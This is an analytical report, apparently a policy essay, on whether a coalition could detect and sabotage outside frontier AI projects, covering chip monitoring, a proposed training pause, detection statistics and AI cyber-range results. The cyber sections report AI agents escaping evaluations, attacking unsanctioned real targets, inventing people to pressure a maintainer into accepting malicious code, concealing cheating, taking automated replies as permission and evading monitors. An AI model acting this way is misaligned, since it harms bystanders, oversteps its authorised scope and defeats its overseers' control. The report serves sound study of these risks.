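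Buyers also leave records. Fithian points out that an American company that buys $10 million worth of computers will tell the tax authorities, because otherwise it would lose a large deduction. Such records help Washington find chips in the United States, but they help much less in China or Russia, whose tax records a coalition could not read.

Smuggling shows how much monitors can miss without the other side's cooperation. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets, and that the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. Even if each was worth only a tenth of a chip used for Astra, they would equal 200,000 Astra chips, twice Fithian's minimum. TSMC is the most important choke point in the supply chain, so this is a bad sign for chip accounting. Outsiders eventually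 learned roughly how many chips Huawei had obtained, but only after it had them.

### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper on how governments could pause frontier training for about ten years. They call their plan a hardwired pause. Factories would switch from making chips that can train new models to making inference-only chips, which can run approved models but are impractical for training. As the new chips arrived, governments would retire the old ones.

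Three of the researchers, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, concede in the newspaper article *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that it may be impossible to detect someone training a small model on a single computer. But they argue that training a model significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Anyone doing this secretly would have to convince the world all that time that the chips were doing something else, such as answering customers' questions.

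Another of the researchers, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, writes in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (2026) that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing AI chips. He is not a neutral source, since he runs a non-profit that warns the public about AI and his article urges Congress to impose a moratorium. Even if he is right, the remaining 0.1% could matter. Suppose the world has 20 million training-capable chips. The 20,000 left uncontrolled could do in about 25 months what 100,000 chips do in five. But they would probably be scattered among many owners, and anyone cheating would have to collect them without being noticed.

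The plan also depends on chips that can't be adapted for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a review of 34 possible methods, rates the manufacture of inference-only chips as moderately feasible and one to four years away. It says users could probably convert some of today's inference chips for training without much effort, as someone has already done with one of Amazon's. Eichengreen and colleagues suggest building an approved model's weights into the chip itself, which would make conversion much harder.

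*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines a scenario in which the United States and China pause AI development from 2035 to 2040 while inspectors count chips and audit data centres. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. If the stock doubled, for example, a cheat who diverted the same share of it would need half as long. Stopping the production of training chips would solve this problem.

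All of this assumes that the main rivals agree. Fithian and his co-author Wesley Holliday told Nautilus that they had studied only a plan in which the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can verify that the other has. Fithian said imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than agreeing on one, though a handful of governments could slow a superpower down a lot by withholding parts of the supply chain. The 99.9% estimate therefore applies to a broad agreement and not to a small coalition, which could not enter Chinese data centres to make its own count.

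### How better algorithms shrink the target

Eichengreen and colleagues say that the pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient. The next table shows how quickly better algorithms could reduce the number of chips needed to match Astra in a year-long secret run. It assumes Astra was trained on 100,000 chips for five months and uses the range of published estimates of efficiency gains, from threefold to 60-fold a year.

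| Years from now | Chips needed at 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42,000 | 42,000 | 42,000 |
| 1 | 14,000 | 4,200 | 700 |
| 2 | 4,600 | 420 | 12 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 42 | Fewer than 1 |

A site with 14,000 chips would still draw about 20 megawatts. One with 700 would draw about one megawatt and could fit in an ordinary commercial building. At the threefold rate, a single chip would be enough after ten years.

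The later figures should not be taken literally, because efficiency cannot improve at these rates forever. It would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because developers could no longer run large experiments. But it would have to slow a great deal for inspectors to keep detecting secret projects. Suppose they could reliably find any project that used 1,000 chips for a year, and nothing smaller. A secret copy of Astra would stay above that threshold for ten years only if efficiency improved by no more than about 45% a year. If the dangerous model needed ten times as much compute as Astra, the maximum would be about 83% a year. Both rates are far below the lowest estimate of the current rate.

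A coalition that continued its own research would make covert development harder to detect if its methods leaked. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that Chinese companies a few months behind can get more out of the same compute by using efficiency gains that American laboratories have already proven. A hidden project could do the same with the coalition's methods.

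Barnett notes that if anyone had already created a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to look for more than hidden training and monitor even the small clusters that could run the model. Satellites would be nearly useless for finding clusters that small.

### An index of hiding and finding

Nuclear inspectors face a similar race between hiding and finding, and Allison and Herzog have put it into a simple formula:

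RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

The Relative Advantage Index (RAI) compares how well a state can hide a nuclear weapons programme at time t (P) with how well others can detect one (D). For 2025, P is set at 20 and D at 50, so the index starts at −30, well in the detectors' favour.

P then grows smoothly towards a ceiling of 120, because companies keep improving AI and other tools that also help with bombs. D rises in steps, because governments tend to improve detection after a crisis, as they did after discovering Iraq's secret programme in 1991. A second formula turns the index into the chance of detection, which is about 89% when the index is at −5, 55% at zero and 21% at +5. A fairly small change in the index could therefore take inspectors from catching almost all cheats to missing most of them.

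Allison and Herzog combine three speeds of AI progress with two levels of investment in detection, for a total of six scenarios. In the baseline, detection improves by 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven. In the "moonshot", it improves by 12, 10 and 10 points in years one, three and six, and the sensors also become more precise. They assume a 5% chance each year that some state starts a secret programme. In a variant, states become up to four times as likely to try when hiding gets easy. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

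| AI progress | P doubles about every | Hiding overtakes detection after | Baseline | Moonshot | Baseline, more states try | Moonshot, more states try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 36 months | 6.3 years | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive | 25 months | 4.4 years | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative | 7 months | 1.1 years | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

(The years in the third column are for baseline detection.)

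Better detectors almost eliminate the risk if AI progress is slow. If progress is very fast, they hardly help unless more states are tempted to seek a bomb, and even then the risk stays high. Allison and Herzog conclude that when progress is very fast, governments would do better to control the spread of the technology or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. They also find that when hiding improves quickly, bringing a detector upgrade forward by two years helps more than doubling its size.

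They warn that the index is a heuristic for organising the analysis and does not predict anything. Nobody has measured a state's ability to hide on a scale from 0 to 120. The 5% comes from assuming that ten technologically advanced states each have a 0.5% chance of starting a secret programme in any year. They check it against the clandestine programmes discovered since 1991, but that count leaves out any that nobody found. One of their sensitivity results looks wrong. They assume that inspectors have at least a 10% chance of finding a programme, and write that raising this to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios. By their own formula, the risk would fall by only about 6%.

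The comparison is useful for AI mostly because of the speeds. Training efficiency that triples every year doubles about every seven and a half months, so even the lowest estimate is close to the fastest scenario in the table. The units are different, and a coalition could improve its detection faster than the IAEA has. But a bomb-maker always needs a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium, which limits how small a nuclear programme can get. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for the compute needed to train a dangerous AI.

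### False alarms

A coalition also has to avoid accusing the innocent, which is hard when covert projects are rare. Suppose 5,000 sites have enough computing power to be suspicious, five of them are training forbidden models, and the coalition's system flags 90% of the guilty sites and 2% of the innocent ones. On average, it will flag 4.5 guilty sites and about 100 innocent ones, so only about 4% of alerts will be real. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

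| Assumption | Guilty sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| The system flags 99% of guilty sites | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| It flags only 0.2% of innocent sites | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| A second, independent check of each alert, with the same error rates | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 50,000 suspicious sites instead of 5,000 | 4.5 | 1,000 | 0.4% |

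Detecting more of the covert sites hardly changes the share of alerts that are false, but clearing more of the innocent sites changes it a lot. In the last row, better algorithms make smaller sites dangerous, so the coalition has to watch many more buildings, and nearly all the additional alerts are false.

The coalition's options after an alert depend on whether the host cooperates. Under a treaty, inspectors could visit about 100 sites and find out which four or five were guilty. A coalition that could not send inspectors would have to either carry out further remote surveillance or attack. In the earlier example of bombing a weak state, an attack is worthwhile only if the site has at least an 8% chance of being guilty. That threshold is low, but in the starting case the chance is only 4 or 5%.

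Better AI could help most by ruling out innocent sites. By comparing satellite pictures, electricity use, shipping records and job advertisements for all 5,000 sites, it might find harmless explanations for most of the alerts. The organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban already uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes by combining seismic, sound and radiation data, and intelligence agencies use it to look for illegal purchases in trade records. But Allison and Herzog note that promising software can sit unused for years while officials argue about secrecy and testing. Developers can also train software on past nuclear explosions and earthquakes, whereas nobody has a collection of known covert AI projects.

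Extra analysis would not help much if all the signals had the same cause. A commercial data centre and a forbidden one use the same chips, power and cooling, so an AI that examined all three signals would be looking at roughly the same evidence three times. The 67% in the table requires a second check that fails for different reasons, such as a report from someone who works at the site. Those outside the coalition will have AI too, and could use it to design false records and decoys.

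### Knowing where a data centre is does not show what it does

A coalition could know the address of every large data centre and still not know which ones broke its rule. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require exported chips to confirm their location by contacting a server. That would help find smuggled chips, but a chip in the right building can still run a forbidden training job. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists what states might want to verify, including the properties of a training run, the results of safety tests and how people use the finished model, but from outside, a coalition can at best estimate a site's computing power.

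MAIM requires rivals to notice a bid for superintelligence in time to sabotage it. AI Frontiers objects that compute, chips and data centres may be poor measures of progress, because a new algorithm or a better way of learning from data can matter as much. Washington might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and respond with sabotage, or miss a new model design and do nothing. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for spies to report it, and the work may be spread over many laboratories and sites.

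The objection about algorithms is fair, but AI Frontiers' main example, DeepSeek's R1, supports it only partly. R1 surprised people because it was cheap, but its training run was large enough that the MIRI draft would ban it. A coalition looking only at chips would have had some chance of noticing the run, but much less chance of judging how good the model was. The hardwired pause partly avoids this problem because its rule applies to the chips themselves, so inspectors need to know what a chip can do but not what its owner intends. But that requires control of the factories and access to the chips already sold.

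*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists mandatory reports, audits and espionage as alternatives to monitoring compute. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes a proposal to let American and Chinese inspectors into each other's AI companies, where they could read internal messages, work logs and code but not change anything. According to the article, this access should let them enforce quite detailed rules, such as a ban on AI that does AI research by itself. Both governments would have to agree to the inspections, even though inspectors could copy what they saw.

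Without that agreement, the coalition would have to rely on espionage. A spy could copy a laboratory's methods as easily as an inspector could, so the laboratory's government would have good reason to treat the spy as a thief. AI Frontiers warns that both sides could then respond with more secrecy and false information about their progress. The coalition would spy most on the projects it feared most, and getting caught spying on those projects would do the most damage.

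## Evidence on cyber operations: whether a lead can disable outside projects

Once a coalition had identified a forbidden project, it would probably try hacking before missiles, because hacking kills fewer people and is easier to deny. Evaluators have tested AI more thoroughly on hacking than on any other capability the coalition would need. Public tests measure whether a model can find flaws in software and take over a network, but these are only the first steps in disabling a project. No public test measures whether an AI can disable an AI project hardened against attack by a state.

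### What models do in controlled tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated networks called cyber ranges and tells AI agents to break into them. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. The model did not finish Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

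Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was better at The Last Ones. With 3 successes in 10, the true rate could plausibly lie between 7% and 65%, and with 6 in 10, between 26% and 88%. AISI also uses a larger set of shorter tasks to estimate the longest task, measured by how long experts need, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI can't say by how much, because only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more and the newest models solve nearly all of them.

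If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a coalition with a six-month lead can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as its rival can. Even a small difference in general ability can determine whether a model ever gets into a particular network.

The best example is Zero Energy, a harder range that AISI spent five months building. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a company network with no deliberately planted way in and a security design that experts had reviewed. The table compares the results, reported in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, with the earlier ones.

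| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

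(GPT-6 Astra made a twelfth attempt, which an unrelated fault cut short.)

AISI was testing Sol in July, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so the success rate on the range rose from zero to 100% between models only a few months apart. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

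OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in its own safety rules. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

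Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is a more independent test, though Irregular, a security company, worked with OpenAI on it. Irregular set 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI and Irregular can both be right if they mean different things by "hardened". A government that expected sabotage of its most important AI project would presumably try to make it as secure as the targets in Irregular's hardest category.

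### What the ranges leave out

Because of a setup error in Zero Energy, the models began with access to internal systems that AISI had not intended to give them, though without any login credentials. The range also ended early. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* explains that the goal was to obtain an encrypted version of an administrator's password. The network was smaller and simpler than a real company's, with no cloud services, no users, and no security team watching for attacks.

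In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He added that the range may be better protected than many real company networks. That is alarming for companies, but a secret state laboratory would not be run like most companies.

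AISI thinks its tests may also understate what the models can do, since the models invented methods it had not seen before. At $168 a run, a coalition could afford thousands of attempts, but extra attempts help much less when the owner may detect them. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and a 20% chance of failing in a way that alerts the owner, who then closes the way in. The coalition's chance of success is then at most 5/(5 + 20), or 20%, however many attempts it can afford.

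Irregular also found the least progress in avoiding notice. Astra averaged 100% on both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for Sol. It scored 52% on evasion, against 51% for Sol. These results are weak evidence because they come from one company's set of 22 small tasks, but a coalition that wants to sabotage a project secretly and repeatedly needs evasion more than anything else.

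### Agents that attacked the wrong targets

In 2026 AI agents also broke into real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a cyber evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that OpenAI effectively lost control of agents that organised themselves to cheat on their task and concealed it. Anthropic found four incidents in its own tests. Its Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected them to the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal and read non-public files.

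AISI also had an incident, which it describes in its *Incident Report*. AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times using seven models, with internet access on and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

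Compared with the ranges, these incidents are better evidence that AI agents can get into real organisations, although none of the organisations was a guarded military site. The agents also often ignored limits. AISI's explanation is that the agent was trying to complete a hard task, which a faulty prompt sometimes made look impossible, but it behaved the same way in some runs where it had what it needed. OpenAI points out that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack but did not say how they could use the open internet. Clearer instructions would therefore probably help, but perhaps not enough. The persistence that makes an agent good at breaking in may also lead it to ignore its limits.

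### Whether a coalition could trust AI with enforcement

AISI then tested GPT-6 Astra in a full simulation, where it could do no real damage. Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the test's scope in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts software that others will install, which can harm many bystanders at once. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked others. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

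The main weakness of this evidence is that Astra may have behaved differently because of signs that it was in a simulation. AISI had also switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, but a coalition using Astra to sabotage data centres would have to do the same, so the test conditions resemble enforcement more than ordinary use.

OpenAI's own tests suggest the opposite. It set traps to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the surrounding security systems instead. Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that OpenAI and AISI tested different situations. OpenAI modelled its traps on the Hugging Face break-in, so they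 show that Astra avoids one known failure, while AISI found another. OpenAI later added to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

Even a rare failure could be serious for a coalition. If an AI attacked the wrong target in 1% of operations, the chance of at least one such attack over 100 operations would be about 63%. That target might be a hospital, a company in an allied country, or a network connected to the outsider's nuclear forces. The outsider would have no reason to believe the attack was an accident.

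The coalition could require a person to approve each step, but that would slow the operation, and the person would have to understand what the AI was doing. OpenAI found that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its visible reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to. A more cautious coalition might use AI only to find flaws and leave the attacks to human operators, but it would then carry out fewer operations and gain less from its lead in AI.

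### From access to lasting disablement

Even with a perfectly obedient AI, the coalition would have to get through several more steps before it had stopped a project.

To disable an outside project, a coalition would first have to reach its computers. A company that sells AI services has to keep its systems connected to customers, but a secret project has none and can cut its training cluster off from the internet. It would still need to bring in data, software updates and spare parts, any of which might give an attacker a way in. Zero Energy gives little evidence about this step, because the models started inside the network.

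Next, the coalition would have to control a system that could disable the project. An administrator's password might let it delete files or stop a training run. To damage the chips, it would probably have to interfere with power or cooling, which run on industrial control systems. The closest public test is Cooling Tower, a cyber range with no active defenders, which one model completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

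To disable an outside project, an attack would also have to do damage that can't be repaired quickly. A large AI-assisted attack hit Britain's benefits system in late November 2026. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that on the fifth day, millions of claimants still couldn't use many of the online services, which the department was working to restore. This is one case, and the public does not know who carried out the attack or what they were trying to achieve. It suggests that outages last days or weeks even at a government department that was not expecting a war. Stuxnet, which damaged machines as well as files, set Iran's nuclear program back by months at most.

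Breaking chips would probably cause longer delays than deleting files, especially in a country that could not buy replacements. Sabotage and export controls would therefore strengthen each other. Sabotage would achieve less against a state with its own chip factories.

Finally, to disable a project, the coalition would have to destroy every copy of the model. Developers save copies of a partly trained model, and since the finished weights fit on a portable drive, the owner can keep backups in a safe. Suppose training takes 180 days and the coalition interrupts it after every 40 days of work, or four times in all. If the backups survive, training takes 200 days when each interruption lasts five days, and 300 when each lasts 30. If the coalition destroyed every copy each time, the project would have to start over and would never finish. But hackers can't reach a backup that isn't connected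 to any network, so someone would have to find it and steal it.

Quietly corrupting an outside project's training, so that the backups were spoiled too, might waste months before the owner noticed. This would be the most useful kind of sabotage for a coalition, but no public test measures it. The owner could guard against it by testing the model regularly and keeping older copies.

In the rule for when a preventive attack is worthwhile, s is the chance that the attack stops the project for long enough to matter. Suppose the coalition has a 50% chance of getting inside, a 95% chance of taking control once inside, and a 20% chance of then doing damage that lasts six months. Then s is about 10%. The range results bear mainly on the 95%. If that chance had been only 50% a year earlier, s would have risen from 5% to about 10%, but about nine in ten attacks would still fail, and the owner would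 learn from each failure.

### Whether the same AI protects the outsider

An AI that finds flaws for an attacker can also find them for a system's owner. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes using leading models to look for mistakes in AISI's own research platform. Defenders have some advantages, since they can read their own code, test it without fear of being caught, and switch off whatever they don't need. But an attacker needs only one way in, so defenders have to close all of them.

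Developers try to give defenders an advantage by letting them use the strongest tools first. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them to defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Restricting access may not work for long. According to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), unauthorised users reached the restricted Mythos model through a contractor.

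OpenAI and Irregular are reporting the flaws that Astra found to the software's maintainers, who can then fix them. The software includes a common browser and a widely used open-source database, which a foreign AI project might well be running too. Each fix that protects a coalition's hospitals and banks may therefore also close a way into an outsider's data centre that the coalition could have used for sabotage. Keeping the flaws secret would leave the coalition's own citizens exposed to anyone else who found them, and with AI improving this fast, someone probably would find them within months.

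An outsider can defend itself without the best model. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Hugging Face analysed the July break-in with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, because the safeguards on the leading American models interfered. AISI found that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks.

The most important unknown here is how much protection a slightly older model gives. Irregular's results allow a rough guess. If an outsider used a model as good as Sol to fix the flaws behind the 34 challenges Sol solved, and Astra could also solve all 34, the coalition would be left with 52 of Astra's 86 successes. A lead of a few months would then still be a large advantage. But those challenges used ordinary products, and an outsider could run fewer programs and isolate them better. A direct test would set the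 newest model against a network defended by an older one. AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges, but Zero Energy had no defending AI.

A coalition's cyber advantage would probably be greatest just after it became the first to get a much better model, because the model could find many old flaws that nobody had fixed. Fewer flaws would remain once owners had used similar models to clean up their software. The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days. The coalition would therefore have to use its advantage quickly, perhaps before it was sure which projects were dangerous.

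Outsiders could also retaliate. A coalition of rich democracies is more exposed than a sealed data centre because it has many online banks, power companies and public services, and it can't disconnect them all. An outsider unable to reach the coalition's best-defended laboratories could still attack its hospitals and benefits offices, which would make sabotage riskier for the coalition even if every operation against the outsider went as planned.

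## The measured lead and what chip export controls have done to it

How well an outsider can defend itself depends partly on how far its AI trails the coalition's. Several organisations have measured the gap between American and Chinese models, and their estimates range from two to 14 months.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, scores models on its Capabilities Index. Its page *Open-weight models* lists a separate measurement of hacking ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also covers only hacking. In April 2026, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model. Amodei gave his own estimate in his November essay, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

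| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, early 2026 | Best open-weight models with best closed ones | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, since 2023 | Chinese models with American ones | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| AISI, hacking, mid-2026 | Best open-weight models with closed ones | 4 months on short tasks, just under 7 on simulated networks |
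| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | The best open-weight model with closed ones | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, five fields, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own choice of tests, April 2026 | The same | About 2 months |
| Amodei, November 2026 | American companies with Chinese models | "Rarely more than 6-12 months" |

Amodei gave an upper limit, so he presumably thinks the lead is usually shorter. He was explaining why a six-week delay was a large sacrifice, which gave him a reason to choose a low number. In May his company had said the lead was "at least several months". Epoch's average of seven months fits both statements. The longest gap Epoch has found since 2023 is 14 months, well short of the two or three years that Aschenbrenner thought possible.

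### Why the measurements disagree

Part of the disagreement is about which models to compare. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, Chinese laboratories seem to have begun keeping their best models to themselves. American developers also hold models back. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, reports Amodei as saying that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026. A government with early access to such a model would have a longer lead than any public comparison shows.

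The choice of tests matters even more. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a private set of abstract puzzles, DeepSeek scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. Developers can train on questions that resemble public tests, and a test can no longer separate good models once they all score above 90%. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the gap between the best American and Chinese models on one general-knowledge test shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. Much of that change came from scores nearing the test's maximum, so it doesn't show that China had caught up. *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Tests can also overstate the gap, according to the same post, because outside companies that host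 open models sometimes run them badly.

CAISI tries to get around saturated tests by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, much as examiners do with students and exam questions. On its scale, every extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 12, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek solves half the time. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and some of them are secret, so its eight-month estimate of the lead is more credible than DeepSeek's two-month estimate.

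Most of the gaps in the table are also backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader had what the follower has now. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long the follower will take to reach what the leader has now. The forward-looking gap matters more to a coalition that wants to act before outsiders catch up. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) reports that in June the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, matching an American model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had reached 60. The American frontier had therefore gained nine points in 3.4 months. If Chinese developers improved at the same speed, they would also need 3.4 months to reach 60, and at half the speed they would need nearly seven.

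The gap changes abruptly with each release. AISI found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind on hacking in 2025 and four to seven months behind in 2026. It cautioned that this did not show whether they would match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made. The next large Chinese release, Moonshot's Kimi K3, did not settle that question. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and CAISI tested the model and found it better than GLM-5.2 at offensive hacking but far behind the best American models.

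Customers often don't need the best model. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the newest of these models can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. If a coalition threatened to cut an outsider off from American AI services, the outsider could therefore largely replace them.

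### What closes a lead

Chinese developers get similar results from much less compute. Epoch estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train and that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, about 11 times as many, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, against GPT-5's 150. If training becomes three to 60 times as efficient each year, ordinary progress over those months would explain a 1.7- to sevenfold difference. If the estimates are right, something else explains the rest. Copying is an obvious candidate, though Moonshot may have better engineers or train more narrowly.

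Competitors can copy some work freely and legally, through published papers, open-weight models and researchers who change jobs. California, where most leading American laboratories are, doesn't enforce contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. A coalition could stop its companies from publishing, but controlling where thousands of people work would be much harder.

Distillation, which means training on a stronger model's answers, requires access to the leader's product. It saves a follower much of the work of assembling good training data. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories create thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect such answers. It also says they use American models as research assistants, which speeds up their own work. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, but OpenAI and Google have made similar complaints.

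A follower can distill only the models that the leader sells, and it still needs a minimum of compute to train on the answers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be one reason why Kimi K3 is weak at writing exploits. American companies block most requests for working exploits, so a follower would find few examples to copy. If so, the lead may last longer in hacking, the ability a coalition would need most, than in general ability. The leader can also stop distillation by not selling its best model, but it would lose the revenue that pays for the next one. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks that American companies have already made distillation hard enough for Chinese companies to start falling behind, but offers no measurement.

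A measured lead of seven months could disappear overnight if someone stole the weights of the leader's best model, and benchmarks don't measure that risk. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic now trains sensitive models on isolated clusters to make theft harder and has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The fixes are only partly reassuring, since they mean Anthropic had at least that many vulnerabilities.

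### Chips as leverage

An outsider that copies a leader's methods still needs chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic to the US Senate, said access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. American export controls are also the main current test of whether a leading coalition can hold back a powerful outsider by economic means.

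The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained the general mechanism in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Some international networks run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the panopticon effect) and shut others out (the chokepoint effect). SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries messages between banks, gave the United States both powers, which helped with the policing tasks of detecting and disabling. Washington used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist money after 2001, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks.

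The supply chain for AI chips has several such hubs, in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. Washington can apply its export controls to many foreign factories because they use American tools and software, but it still had to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to restrict their own exports. A coalition that wanted this leverage would need all of these governments to cooperate for as long as the policing lasted, so it could not consist of only one or two states.

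In October 2022, the United States stopped sales to China of AI chips above a certain performance and many of the tools for making them. Nvidia designed the H800 to fall just below the limit, a gap Washington closed a year after the first controls. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. When DeepSeek's success led people to call the controls useless, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that it made them more important. Anthropic reasons that better algorithms make compute more valuable rather than replacing it, and that developers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

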